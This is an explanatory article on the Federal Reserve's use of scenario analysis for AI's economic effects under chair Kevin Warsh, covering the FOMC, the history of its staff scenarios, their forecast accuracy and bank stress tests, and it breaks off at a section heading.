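# Scenario analysis as the Federal Reserve's method for AI uncertainty

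## What Warsh announced in November 2026

The Federal Reserve (the Fed) is the central bank of the United States. Congress has given it two goals, maximum employment and stable prices, and its main tool for both is a short-term interest rate. A change in that rate takes many months to affect hiring and spending, so officials have to set it based on where they expect the economy to go. Artificial intelligence has made the economy harder to predict. It might raise growth for decades, put many people out of work, or fail to repay the money that companies are spending on it, and a central bank would want to respond differently in each case.

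On 16 November 2026 the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, told a conference in San Francisco that staff at the Fed's Board in Washington had begun building scenarios to work through possibilities of this kind. A scenario is a consistent account of how the economy could develop if stated assumptions hold, with no claim that they will. Forecasters also produce a baseline forecast, the single path they treat as their central expectation, and no report of the speech suggests that the staff have stopped producing one. Pringle (2026), in *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*, quotes Warsh as describing the method as "stylized, model-based frameworks". A stylized model leaves out most of the detail of a real economy to follow one or two mechanisms clearly. Warsh said the results were illustrations, not forecasts.

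Warsh said "SI", for "super intelligence", rather than "AI" because an executive order from President Trump requires federal agencies to use that term (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*). "Super intelligence" usually means a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, but the Fed uses it for AI in general, including AI that turns out to be a poor investment.

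### The three scenarios

Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) quotes Warsh on each of his three AI scenarios. In the most favourable, a shared boom, AI raises productivity and the gains go to workers as well as owners of capital. Growth in real GDP (output adjusted for inflation) "rises persistently above its long-run average", and the country stays close to full employment.

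In the displacement scenario, growth is also above its long-run average, but AI replaces some workers whom it would have made more productive in the shared boom. Automation and what Warsh called labor market frictions (the time and trouble it takes to retrain, move or find a new employer) push unemployment above the level consistent with full employment.

The third path is disappointment. After companies have invested heavily and share prices have risen a long way, investors come to expect lower returns. Share prices fall, the economy slows, and there is "a more notable rise in unemployment" than under displacement. The economy recovers in time, "but without the productivity gains". Forecasters would normally expect an economy to return to roughly its old path after a recession, but in this scenario the path that people had been investing for never existed.

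Warsh said that many other outcomes could be drawn, "probably including one that will prove most accurate". Taken literally, this means there is less than a 50% chance that one of his three scenarios will turn out to be the best description. So it would be a mistake to treat them as a complete list and divide 100% of the probability among them.

Both of the high-growth scenarios depend on an acceleration that has not happened yet. Inquisitr reports that Warsh called recent US productivity growth fairly strong but said it had not yet "broken out definitively and structurally". He thinks it might because AI could speed up the production of ideas. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Outlines Three Super Intelligence Scenarios for U.S. Jobs and Growth* (2026), he said this sets AI apart from earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internal combustion engine. A tool that only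 makes existing work faster raises the level of output once, as firms adopt it, and growth then returns to its old rate. If the tool also speeds up research, it can raise the growth rate itself for as long as the extra ideas keep coming. The phrase "persistently above" describes this higher growth rate, which is a much stronger claim than a one-time rise in output.

Warsh also raised a danger outside the three scenarios. He said that AI gives new power to "bad actors", a remark that *Kevin Warsh says Fed staff are modelling AI from boom to slowdown* (Stan, 2026) also reports, and that the Fed was thinking especially about weak points in critical infrastructure. He did not make clear whether the staff are modelling an attack on, for example, the payment system.

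### What the Fed has kept to itself

Warsh did not name the models in his announcement, and "stylized frameworks" could mean anything from a handful of equations to a simulation of the whole economy. He gave no figures for growth, unemployment or falls in share prices in any scenario, and no probabilities. He described the scale, scope and timing of AI's effects as open questions.

Warsh also did not connect the scenarios to an interest-rate decision or comment on the Fed's next move. EconoTimes' *Fed Debate Widens as Warsh Rejects Routine Forward Guidance* (2026) describes him as declining, as a matter of practice, to signal coming decisions, so he would probably have said nothing about December whatever the staff had found. He left out inflation too, although Rugaber points out that many of his colleagues blame data-centre construction for part of it. This omission is harder to explain,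 because price stability is half of the Fed's job and no one can yet work out what the interest rate should be from a scenario that gives growth and unemployment but not inflation.

Some coverage made the exercise sound more developed than this. Fortune headlined Pringle's article "Wall Street-style contingencies", a phrase Warsh did not use. Pringle justifies the comparison by saying that Wall Street firms routinely plan for a range of outcomes and that Warsh once worked at one, Morgan Stanley, as a vice president and executive director. The main example is JPMorgan, which set up a "war room" in January 2025 to analyse the policies Trump had campaigned on. Bank of America and Citigroup reportedly did something similar.

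The comparison is loose. A bank opens a war room to decide what it and its clients should do. A contingency plan, in the strict sense, is an action that an institution agrees in advance to take if a stated event occurs or a stated threshold is reached. Warsh said that the staff were evaluating "various contingencies", meaning things that might happen, but he did not describe any action the Fed would take in response, so on the public evidence it has scenarios but no contingency plan.

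### How the Fed sets interest rates

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) decides interest rate policy. It has twelve voting members: the seven governors on the Board in Washington, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and four of the other eleven regional Reserve Bank presidents, who take turns. The remaining seven presidents join the debate but don't vote. The chair leads the discussion but has only one vote, so Warsh's views on AI can't decide policy unless a majority votes with him.

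Before each of the committee's eight scheduled meetings a year, the Board's economists send it the Tealbook, a briefing on the outlook and the policy options. The same staff produce the AI scenarios. The Fed keeps each Tealbook confidential for about five years, so outsiders cannot check whether the scenarios have appeared in one.

The committee votes on a target range for the federal funds rate, the rate at which banks lend to one another overnight. The Fed keeps the rate inside that range mainly by setting the interest it pays on banks' deposits. A bank that can earn nearly 4% at the Fed has little reason to lend to another bank for much less. Mortgage rates and companies' borrowing costs loosely follow what investors expect the federal funds rate to be over the coming years.

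Whether a given interest rate is high or low depends on the neutral rate, which nobody can observe. The neutral rate, which economists write as r*, is the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. Suppose the federal funds rate is 4% and people expect inflation of 2.5%, so the inflation-adjusted rate is 1.5%. If the neutral rate is 1%, the Fed is holding spending back a little. If AI then raised the neutral rate to 2% without anyone noticing, policy would go from mildly tight to mildly loose even though the FOMC had kept the federal funds rate at 4%.

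The labour market has a counterpart, the natural rate of unemployment or u*, which is the unemployment rate consistent with full employment and stable inflation. It is never zero, because some people are always between jobs. When unemployment is above u*, the Fed can usually lower it by cutting rates without setting off inflation, but once unemployment is at u*, a cut mostly raises prices. In *Productivity growth and the challenge of real-time policymaking* (2026), John Williams, president of the New York Fed, counts both natural rates among the "famous star variables" and treats changes in them as a leading example of structural change that policymakers have to recognise as it happens.

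In the displacement scenario, Warsh put unemployment above the full-employment level, which is usually a reason to cut interest rates. But the frictions he blamed for it are also the textbook reason for u* itself to rise. If laid-off office workers need three years to become electricians, lower rates will not shorten their training, and rate cuts cannot eliminate some of the extra unemployment. How much would have to be estimated with the models, and Warsh did not give their results.

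The shared boom is ambiguous too, and Fed officials have emphasized different effects on interest rates. Warsh used to stress that AI would let the economy grow faster without worsening inflation, so the Fed could lower rates. Three days before the San Francisco speech, the Fed's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, said that if AI permanently raises productivity growth, firms will want to invest and borrow more, which will raise "the level of interest rates" even if inflation falls. In the terms above, r* goes up. Both mechanisms can operate at once, and the right rate depends on which is stronger and which comes first.

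Another Fed official had already approached AI this way in a speech from the Philadelphia Fed in March 2026. The official set out three scenarios for productivity growth and considered what each would mean for the long-run federal funds rate. Warsh did not connect his scenarios to interest rates in November, but the March speech covered only productivity and not a fall in share prices.

### The Productivity and Jobs Task Force

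The conference at which Warsh spoke was part of a wider review of how the Fed works. On 17 June 2026, after his first meeting as chair, he announced five task forces. According to the Washington Examiner's *Warsh announces five task forces to overhaul Fed* (2026), they cover the Fed's communications, its balance sheet, its data sources, productivity and jobs, and how it thinks about inflation. He told all of them to start from first principles, examine current practice and propose next steps.

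The Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) lists the three leaders of the productivity and jobs group and their posts. Marc Andreessen is a cofounder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Charles I. (Chad) Jones is a Stanford economist who mainly studies how new ideas drive growth and is on leave at the AI company Anthropic. Asha Sharma is an executive vice president at Microsoft and runs its Xbox business. All three work in or for the technology industry, and Harris calls them "true believers" in *My Warsh decoder ring*. Their task is to survey the pace, reach and economic impact of technologies such as AI and explain what they mean for the Fed's two goals.

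Warsh gave the group more pointed questions on 28 August, in a speech on the Federal Reserve's website (2026). He asked how much of the early surplus from AI goes to the owners of scarce assets, such as AI labs, chipmakers, energy producers and cloud providers, and how much reaches other businesses and consumers later. He also asked what will happen to the price of tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies meter and charge for their models, and whether older models will end up selling for little more than it costs to run them. If competition drives the price of AI down to its running cost, customers get most of the benefit, and the companies that built the data centres may never earn back what they spent. The technology could therefore succeed while its investors are disappointed, an outcome that does not fit neatly into any of the three scenarios either.

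Andreessen described another possible outcome at the conference. Brown (2026), in *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*, reports the argument as a preview of Andreessen's contribution to the task force's report. Andreessen divides the economy into industries that change fast, such as technology and media, and industries where regulation and weak competition block change, such as health care, education and housing. The slow industries account for some of the biggest items in American household budgets. AI could therefore work very well and still leave national growth about where it was: "We may just continue to stagnate." In that case there would be no boom or mass displacement, and not necessarily a crash. The argument illustrates Warsh's caveat about outcomes that the staff had not drawn.

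Executives at the same event told Warsh about much larger effects. Max Levchin, who runs the lending company Affirm, said that AI had made its engineers five times more productive and had cut the cost of developing new features by 80%. The second figure follows from the first, since a fivefold rise in output per engineer cuts the cost of each feature to a fifth. Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe said that twice as many new businesses were launching on its platform each week as a year before. Erik Wexler, who heads the health system Providence, said that software that transcribes appointments was saving some physicians two to four hours a day, although Andreessen expects little to change in health care. None of this contradicts Warsh's remark that national productivity has yet to break out. Software engineers are a small part of the workforce, and an hour that a doctor saves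 on paperwork raises measured output only if the doctor uses it for work that the statistics count. Jones, the one academic economist among the leaders, sat in the audience but did not speak, because Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public.

Warsh has asked all five task forces for recommendations by the end of 2026, though he warned in October that some might be late. Each works independently with help from Fed staff and reports to the FOMC, which is not bound by their advice. The scenarios are a separate project, which Warsh credited to the Board's staff. Nothing in the accounts of the speech indicates that the staff will wait for the task force to finish.

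### The rate decision in December

Meanwhile, the FOMC is raising rates, more because of current inflation than because of AI's long-run effects. In July, three regional Fed presidents, Lorie Logan, Beth Hammack and Neel Kashkari, dissented because they wanted tighter policy, according to *FOMC rate decision could mark return of dissenters, offer clues for December* (Hoffman, 2026). In September, after months in which Trump had pressed for a cut, the committee voted 12–0 for the first increase since July 2023, raising the target range to 3.75% to 4.00%.

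At its meeting of 27–28 October the committee left the range unchanged. The minutes came out two days after Warsh's speech, and *The Fed came close to an October rate hike, FOMC minutes show* (Rogers, 2026) quotes the main passages. Some participants favoured another quarter-point increase. They saw few signs of inflation abating, and a few of them warned that delay could let it become entrenched or force a larger and more disruptive rise later. A few of those who supported holding called the decision "a close call". Several were reassured that investors already expected increases in December and in 2027. The reasoning is that long-term borrowing costs reflect expected future rates, so if markets already expect a rise, some of the tightening happens before the committee votes.

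The next decision is due on 9 December, at the end of a two-day meeting, and almost everyone expects a quarter-point increase. On 18 November, futures prices implied a 91.7% chance of that increase, an 8.3% chance of a half-point one and no chance of a hold. The economic commentator Mark Hamrick wrote that by 6 December the chance of a quarter-point increase, to a range of 4.00% to 4.25%, had risen to about 96%. RSM's *Market Minute* (2026) forecasts the same move. Opinion differs more on what will follow. In late October, economists at the bank Natixis expected December's increase to be the last, while International Business Times' *A Fed Rate Hike Is Widely Expected Next Week* (2026) reports a poll in which economists thought another was likely in early 2027.

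Trump has said that Warsh called him in the week before the meeting to say that the economy was in great shape, and Brooks (2026), in *How Will Markets Trade the Fed?*, takes the call as one reason to expect a tough message on inflation. The figures are more mixed. Output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, but as Hamrick points out, payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November, and unemployment edged down only because the labour force (people working or looking for work) got smaller. Fast growth with weak hiring would fit the early stages of the displacement scenario, but it would also fit a single odd month of jobs data.

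## Deciding what scenarios add to the staff forecast

The FOMC was reading scenarios long before Warsh announced any about AI. In 2023 the previous chair, Jerome Powell, said that the staff prepare "six or seven or eight alternative simulations" for every policy meeting, and that all the participants read and discuss them (CNN, 2023). Three Fed economists, Herbst, Konzem and Scofield (2026), have since gone through the briefing papers and transcripts that the Fed has released. In *Alternative Scenarios at the Federal Reserve from 1968 to 2020*, they counted 1,265 scenarios, beginning with two about the world gold price in April 1968. That record is long enough to check what the committee has learned from scenarios that it could not have learned from a forecast.

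### How the staff build their outlook

The main part of the Tealbook is the baseline forecast. A large team of Board economists consults several models and uses its judgment to settle on one path for growth, unemployment, inflation and interest rates. The team aims for the most likely outcome, which can differ from the average of all the possible ones. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the economy grows by 2% and a 25% chance that it shrinks by 2%. The most likely outcome is growth of 2%, but the average is 1%. So the baseline can leave out a recession that the staff take quite seriously.

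The alternative scenarios take much less work. The staff usually run each one on a single model, most often FRB/US, the Board's large statistical model of the American economy. They change an assumption or add a shock, use the model to calculate the effects, and report how far the economy departs from the baseline.

The staff also publish ranges around the baseline in the Tealbook, as described in the edition dated 17 January 2020 (Federal Reserve, 2020). They compare their past forecasts with what happened, going back to 1980 for growth and unemployment and to 1998 for inflation, and add the typical errors to the current forecast. In January 2020 they expected growth of 2.3% that year, with a 70% range of 1.0% to 4.0%. They calculate a second set of ranges by running FRB/US many times with shocks drawn at random from 1969 to 2018. With either method, the staff assume that future surprises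 will be about as large as past ones.

A range shows how wrong the baseline might be, but not why. A scenario starts with a cause and traces its effects through the economy, usually without a probability. The cause matters because similarly weak growth can come with very different inflation. In two of the January 2020 scenarios, growth that year was 1.0% and 1.4%. In the first, conflict in the Middle East nearly doubled the price of oil and pushed inflation up to 2.4%, while in the second, weak foreign economies and a strong dollar pulled inflation down to 0.9%.

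### A productivity scenario from 2019

The Tealbook of 19 April 2019 has a scenario close to the optimistic case for AI. In "Stronger aggregate supply", staff asked what would happen if the economy could produce more than they thought (Federal Reserve, 2019). They changed three assumptions. Productivity grew a quarter of a percentage point faster each year than in the baseline, in the recent past as well as the future. The natural rate of unemployment fell to 4.1% by the end of 2019, half a point below the baseline. The share of people in the labour force declined more slowly, and its trend was almost a point higher than in the baseline by the end of 2024.

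The staff ran these assumptions through FRB/US and got the following results. Growth and inflation are annual rates, and unemployment and the federal funds rate are averages for the last quarter of each period.

| Percent | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, baseline | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Growth, stronger supply | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Unemployment, baseline | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
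| Unemployment, stronger supply | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Inflation, baseline | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Inflation, stronger supply | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Federal funds rate, baseline | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Federal funds rate, stronger supply | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Growth is almost a percentage point higher each year, and the extra capacity accounts for only part of this. Households and businesses in the scenario immediately recognise that their future incomes and profits will be higher, so they spend and invest more now, and employers hire more people to meet the demand. Unemployment ends up more than a percentage point below the baseline.

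The federal funds rate runs about a quarter of a point below the baseline, even though unemployment of 2.8% would normally worry a central bank about inflation. The staff explain that policymakers recognise the improvement too, and therefore see less overheating than the unemployment rate alone would suggest.

So the lower interest rate depends on what the staff assumed Fed officials would know. Officials who did not notice the change for several years would see unemployment fall below 3% and might well raise rates. The staff had already modelled mistakes of this kind. According to Herbst and colleagues, in an August 1995 scenario the staff moved the natural rate of unemployment by half a point and assumed that policymakers knew. By January 2016, policymakers in such scenarios had to estimate the true rate from unreliable data, and they made persistent errors. The later approach suits AI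 better, because officials will have to set rates while economists are still arguing about whether productivity has accelerated.

### What is new in the AI scenarios

Pringle's "Wall Street-style" label is misleading, because the Fed has used scenario analysis for more than half a century. Warsh's shared boom and disappointment scenarios also have much in common with two that the staff gave the FOMC in November 1999, near the top of the dot-com boom. One assumed faster productivity growth, and the other assumed a 20% fall in share prices. Projected growth in 2001 was 5.6% in the first and 2.4% in the second, against 3.5% in the baseline. Actual output barely grew that year.

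The displacement scenario is less familiar. The Tealbooks of April 2019 and January 2020 together contain twelve alternative scenarios, and none combines persistently faster growth with higher unemployment than in the baseline. When growth rises for long in these scenarios, unemployment falls. Warsh's staff need a scenario in which both rise, and a model fitted to decades of data in which unemployment mostly fell as growth rose will not produce one unless they adjust it.

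AI scenarios may also need to look further ahead than the 2019 projections, which stop at the end of 2024. That horizon of less than six years is long enough to cover a recession and recovery, but perhaps too short for a technology that could raise the growth rate for decades.

In another change, the public heard about the AI scenarios while the staff were still working on them. Warsh outlined three current scenarios in public. At a press conference in January 2025, Powell called the Tealbook's scenarios "one of the best things" the staff does, and Marketplace's *The Fed’s Tealbook ponders alternate economic scenarios* (2025) described how they help the Fed prepare for unexpected turns, but the latest Tealbooks were still confidential.

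### When past errors are a poor guide

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. Under risk, people can work out the odds, as an insurer can from records of thousands of house fires, while under uncertainty they have no sound basis for odds. The Tealbook's ranges deal with risk, since the staff calculate them from a record of past forecast errors. The effect of AI on employment is closer to uncertainty, because that record contains no period in which software became able to do a large share of office work.

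The 2020 recession shows how badly a forecast range can fail. In the January 2020 Tealbook, the staff judged overall uncertainty to be about average for the past 20 years. Their simulations put the chance of a recession within a year at 7%, and their 70% range for unemployment at the end of the year was 2.7% to 3.6%. A recession began in February. Unemployment reached nearly 15% in April and still averaged almost 7% in the last quarter.

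The scenarios failed too, since none of the six in that Tealbook was a pandemic. The staff had included conflict in the Middle East, where tensions had just spiked, and a foreign slowdown after a weak year abroad. They chose risks that people were already talking about, which is natural but doesn't help much with a complete surprise.

Scenarios proved more useful once the staff knew what was disrupting the economy. In December 2020 the Federal Reserve (2020) still described its baseline as the most likely outcome, but because COVID-19 cases were rising sharply it added a scenario called "Second Round of Severe Restrictions". For one of that month's scenarios, the staff combined a model of how a virus spreads with a small model of the economy, so that people's spending and work responded to the pandemic. The staff could not have estimated these responses from their past forecast errors, which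 came from years without a pandemic. The Fed's position on AI in 2026 is more like its position on COVID-19 in December 2020 than in January 2020, since it knows what might disrupt the economy but is unsure how, when and by how much.

Even the ranges depend on the staff's judgment about which years to count. The staff began their record of inflation errors in 1998, which left out the 1970s, because they thought inflation since the mid-1990s was a better guide to the coming years than inflation in earlier years. Their 70% range for inflation in 2021 was 1.1% to 3.5%, and the actual figure was well above 5%. A 70% range should miss about three times in ten, so one miss proves little, but this miss was very large.

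Scenarios can also be useful years after the staff write them. In December 2024, when a reporter asked about tariffs, Powell referred to work the staff had done years earlier. The September 2018 Tealbook included two scenarios with higher trade barriers. In one, the Fed "sees through" the price increases from tariffs, meaning it doesn't tighten policy in response. Output grows by 0.4% in 2019 in that scenario and shrinks by 0.3% in the other. Officials could therefore see how much reacting to tariffs might reduce output before they had to decide whether to do it.

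The case against relying on scenarios is that the FOMC has to set one interest rate. If the right rate is higher in a boom and lower in a slump, the committee can't work out which rate to set from a list of scenarios without probabilities, and members may cite whichever scenario supports the rate they already wanted. To produce a baseline, the staff have to weigh all the evidence together and commit to a number that others can later check. They also need a baseline to write the scenarios, because they define each one by how it departs from the baseline.

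*Productivity and Employment*, from the economics blog Money and Banking, starts from three possible paths for AI and argues that the evidence to tell them apart is years away. It also argues that settling the debate about AI's future "would barely help" with the question the FOMC has to answer. The committee would still need estimates of the neutral interest rate and the natural rate of unemployment in the meantime. This is a good reason to keep the baseline but a weaker reason to do without scenarios, because a single forecast can't show officials what to do if their estimates of those two rates are wrong.

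### The housing scenarios before 2008

The fall in house prices that began in 2006 is a harder test than the pandemic, because the staff did see it as a risk. In June 2005 the FOMC held a special session on housing. The Federal Reserve's *Material for Special Staff Presentations on Housing Valuations and Monetary Policy* (2005) includes Board economist Joshua Gallin's presentation "Is Housing Overvalued?" A year later the Greenbook, as the staff forecast was then called, included a scenario named "Housing Slump", and in December 2006 it included another, "Extended housing decline".

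Herbst and colleagues reprint the growth figures from the December 2006 Greenbook, but not the fall in house prices that the staff assumed. The same Greenbook included a separate scenario for tighter financial conditions.

| Growth, annual rate, percent | First half of 2007 | Second half of 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Extended housing decline | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
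| Tighter financial conditions | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

In the housing scenario, growth slows but there is no recession, and output ends 2008 about 0.7% below the baseline. In reality, output shrank by about 2.5% during 2008 and ended the year roughly 5% below the baseline. House prices fell by more than a quarter from their 2006 peak, and unemployment reached 10% in October 2009. The staff had the direction right, but the actual output shortfall was about seven times as large as in their scenario.

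Some of that gap may come from assuming too small a fall in house prices, and some of the shortfall had other causes, such as expensive oil. But the table suggests that the gap also arose because the staff treated falling house prices and tighter credit as separate problems, when in 2007 and 2008 they occurred together and made each other worse. Homeowners defaulted, banks and investors lost money on mortgages, lenders cut back, and the shortage of credit pushed house prices down further. Adding the effects of the two scenarios leaves out this interaction, and it gives growth of 1.7% in 2008, still more than four points too high.

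The staff's later models tried to include more of these connections. In the 1999 scenario, a fall in share prices affected the economy through a simple wealth effect, in which people became poorer and spent less. By June 2018, a "financial correction" scenario also had investors demanding more compensation for risk, lenders restricting credit, confidence falling, and the Fed cutting rates until it could cut no further. The small effects in the 2006 table look closer to the 1999 approach.

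Another possible reason is that the staff overestimated what the Fed could do. AIER, a free-market research institute, points out that the staff were still forecasting no recession in September 2008, about ten months after one had begun, and attributes this partly to overconfidence in monetary policy. The FOMC had cut its target from 4.25% to 2.25% between January and March, and the staff's models predicted that this would be enough. The criticism applies to scenarios as well as forecasts, because every scenario assumes how the Fed will respond. If the staff overestimate the effect of a rate cut, even a severe shock will look manageable.

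Potter, in *The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession*, acknowledges that the New York Fed's own economists, like most private forecasters, also failed to predict the fall in house prices, the financial crisis or the recession that followed. Investors were somewhat more worried. The New York Fed's *Blackbook* (2006), a briefing from the same month as the housing scenario, records that futures prices implied a federal funds rate of 4.45% by the end of 2007, down from 4.85% a few weeks earlier. The target at the time was 5.25%, so investors were expecting a slowdown and some rate cuts, but nothing close to a crisis.

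The staff could mistakenly limit the AI disappointment scenario to a fall in share prices. Companies have borrowed to build data centres, so their lenders could lose money too, and the damage would depend heavily on whether those lenders then cut credit to other borrowers.

### How accurate the forecasts and scenarios have been

For each meeting from 2000 until the pandemic, Herbst and colleagues also checked whether the baseline or one of the scenarios came closest to actual growth and inflation a year later. The baseline was closest only 16% of the time. A path picked at random from the six or seven available would have been closest about 14% of the time.

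The baseline can have the smallest average error even if it is rarely the closest forecast. It usually sits in the middle of the scenarios, so whichever way the economy turns, an alternative on that side often ends up closer. The committee could not have known in advance which alternative that would be. The result is better evidence that the staff chose plausible scenarios than that the baseline was poor. Actual outcomes were also spread about as widely around the baseline as the scenarios were, which is further evidence that the scenarios were plausible.

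The one-year horizon also makes some scenarios look too good. "Housing Slump" was the most accurate path of 2006, with a combined error in growth and inflation of 0.08. But the recession had not started by June 2007, so that error covers only the mild early phase of the slump, not the crisis. Even the best scenarios had errors above 2.5 during the financial crisis and the pandemic. Scenarios about financial markets still consistently beat the baseline between 2006 and 2009, while the baseline was often the most accurate in the calmer years from 2012 to 2017.

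Since 2008 the staff have also described the risks in words, stating whether uncertainty is higher than usual and whether growth is more likely to fall below or above the baseline. In the records up to 2020 they never called uncertainty lower than usual. They mostly saw the risks to growth as tilted downwards from 2008 until mid-2017, whereas FOMC participants went back to calling them balanced in 2013. For several of those years the staff warned of a slump that did not come. Such warnings are hard to score, because a slump with a one-in-five chance, for example, would usually not happen even if the staff had judged the risk correctly.

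The number of pessimistic scenarios doesn't indicate how likely a bad outcome is, because the staff did not include more weak-growth scenarios when they thought growth was more likely to fall short of their forecast.

The forecast error most relevant to AI is in productivity. In December 2019 the staff projected long-run productivity growth of about 1.4% a year. Employ America's *The Supply Problem in the Fed's Framework* calculates that output per hour is now more than 4% above the level implied by that projection. The staff underestimated productivity by this much even without a definite AI boom.

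## Borrowing from bank stress tests and market contingency plans

The Fed already runs one set of scenarios that has consequences for banks, its annual stress tests. The Board estimates how the country's largest banks would fare in a severe recession, and the results normally help determine how much capital each bank must have. When the Federal Reserve (2026) published this year's recession scenario in February, it warned that such scenarios "are not forecasts", almost exactly what Warsh said about AI in November. But the Board publishes figures for its recession and has a rule for what a bank must do if it has too little capital to get through one.

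### How the Fed tests banks

A stress test calculates a bank's losses and remaining capital in a prescribed severe scenario. Capital is roughly what the bank owns minus what it owes, and it belongs to the shareholders. Losses reduce capital first, so the bank can still repay its depositors as long as some capital is left.

Board staff first write a path for the economy over the next nine quarters. The Federal Reserve's *2026 June Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test Introduction* (2026) gives the main figures for the 2026 test. A Treasury yield is the interest rate at which the US government borrows, and BBB is the lowest credit rating that investors regard as fairly safe.

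| | 2025 scenario | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | up 5.9 points to 10% | up 5.5 points to 10% |
| Output, peak to trough | down 7.8% | down 4.6% |
| Share prices | down 50% | down 58% |
| House prices | down 33% | down 30% |
| Commercial property prices | down 30% | down 39% |
| Three-month Treasury yield | down 4.3 points to 0.1% | down 3.6 points to 0.1% |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | down 3.3 points to 1.0% | down 1.8 points to 2.3% |
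| Extra interest on BBB company bonds | up 3.9 points to 5.0% | up 4.7 points to 5.7% |

Unemployment peaks at 10% in both years' scenarios. The Board designs the scenario to be harsher when the economy is doing well, so the lower unemployment starts, the more it rises.

Next, staff feed the scenario into the Fed's own models, along with data that each bank reports about its finances and risks, so the Fed, rather than the bank, estimates the losses. The Federal Reserve's *2026 June Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test Background* (2026) describes this step.

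In the 2026 test, the 32 banks lose $708 billion between the start of 2026 and early 2028, according to the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026). Credit cards account for $203 billion of this, more than any other category. The banks also lose $158 billion on business loans and about $77 billion on commercial property loans. They lose 17.1% of their credit card lending but only 1.5% of their ordinary mortgage lending, even though house prices fall by almost a third.

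Banks also keep earning money in a recession. Over the nine quarters, they earn $719 billion in interest and fees after running costs. This covers the losses and the money set aside for bad loans, leaving a combined pre-tax profit of only $1.2 billion. But the losses come sooner than the income that offsets them, so capital dips before it recovers.

The Fed measures the dip with the common equity tier 1 ratio, which compares a bank's highest-quality capital with its assets. The asset total gives risky loans more weight than safe ones and gives government bonds no weight. The legal minimum for the ratio is 4.5%. For the 32 banks together, it falls from 12.8% to 11.2% in the fourth quarter of the scenario and recovers to 12.7% by the end.

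Results vary widely by bank. First Citizens' ratio falls from 11.2% to 6.7%, the lowest of any bank in the test. Charles Schwab, which makes few risky loans, starts at 30.4%, and its ratio rises.

The last step normally turns the result into a capital requirement. Each bank needs the 4.5% minimum plus a "stress capital buffer", and the largest and most interconnected banks also need a surcharge. The buffer is the fall in the bank's ratio during the test plus a year of planned dividends, with a floor of 2.5%. First Citizens' ratio falls by 4.5 points, so this year's result would give it a total requirement of 9% before adding dividends. U.S. Bancorp's ratio falls by one point, so it would probably get the 2.5% floor.

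A bank whose capital ratio drops below its requirement has to restrict dividends, share buybacks and bonuses, and the restrictions tighten as the gap grows. Until 2020 the Fed could also block a bank's planned payouts because of a poor test result, which people called failing the test. Now the result goes into the formula for the bank's capital requirement, and the restrictions apply if the bank doesn't keep enough capital to meet it.

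This year even that link is missing. In February the Board froze existing buffers until 2027, so the 2026 results change no bank's requirement.

### The dispute over disclosure

The freeze came out of a long argument over how much of its stress test the Fed should reveal. Banks complained that the Fed set binding requirements with models they could not properly check. In December 2024 the Fed said it would revise the test, and trade groups representing JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and other banks sued it the same month. In 2025 the Fed opened its models and scenario design to public comment in a 294-page notice, *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models*.

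*Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Federal Reserve Capital Stress Testing* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) gives the proposed timetable. The Fed would publish draft scenarios by 15 October, allow at least 30 days for comments, and publish the final scenarios by 15 February. It would release full documentation of its models by 15 May.

Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Board approved the final rules 6–1 in September 2026. Warsh voted for them, according to the Federal Reserve vote record. The Chinese financial journalist 鲍 writes in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* that the rules closely follow the proposals. Each year the Fed will ask for comments on its scenarios and on any major change to its models. From 2028 it will base each bank's buffer on the average of the bank's last two results. The Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in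 capital requirements without much effect on their overall level.

With averaging, only half the effect of a new danger to banks reaches the capital requirement in the year it first appears in the test. This delay matters little for slow-moving risks such as mortgages, but more for lending to an industry growing as fast as AI.

Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the rules, has a broader objection. In February, he argued in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (Barr, 2026) that putting the models out for comment would cause the tests "to stagnate", and that this was already happening. The 2026 test supports him so far. Because the new models were out for comment, the Fed left its existing models largely unchanged and kept the old buffers. The delay could be a one-off, since the first round of comments covered every model at once.

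Another worry is that banks will learn to do well on the test without becoming safer. If a bank knows that the Fed's model underestimates losses on one kind of loan, it can make more loans of that kind. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, replies that openness makes the test better at capturing the risks banks really take. Banking groups add that openness helps banks plan.

Some critics would cut the link between the test and the capital requirement. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, wants supervisors to use stress tests flexibly, to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks* describes Barr as also favouring non-binding tests, alongside higher minimum requirements.

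Warsh's staff face the same trade-off. A scenario that carries consequences is hard to ignore, but the people it affects will dispute its assumptions, which makes it slow to change. The AI scenarios carry no consequences yet, so the staff can rewrite them whenever the evidence changes, but the FOMC can also ignore them.

### What Silicon Valley Bank's failure does and doesn't prove

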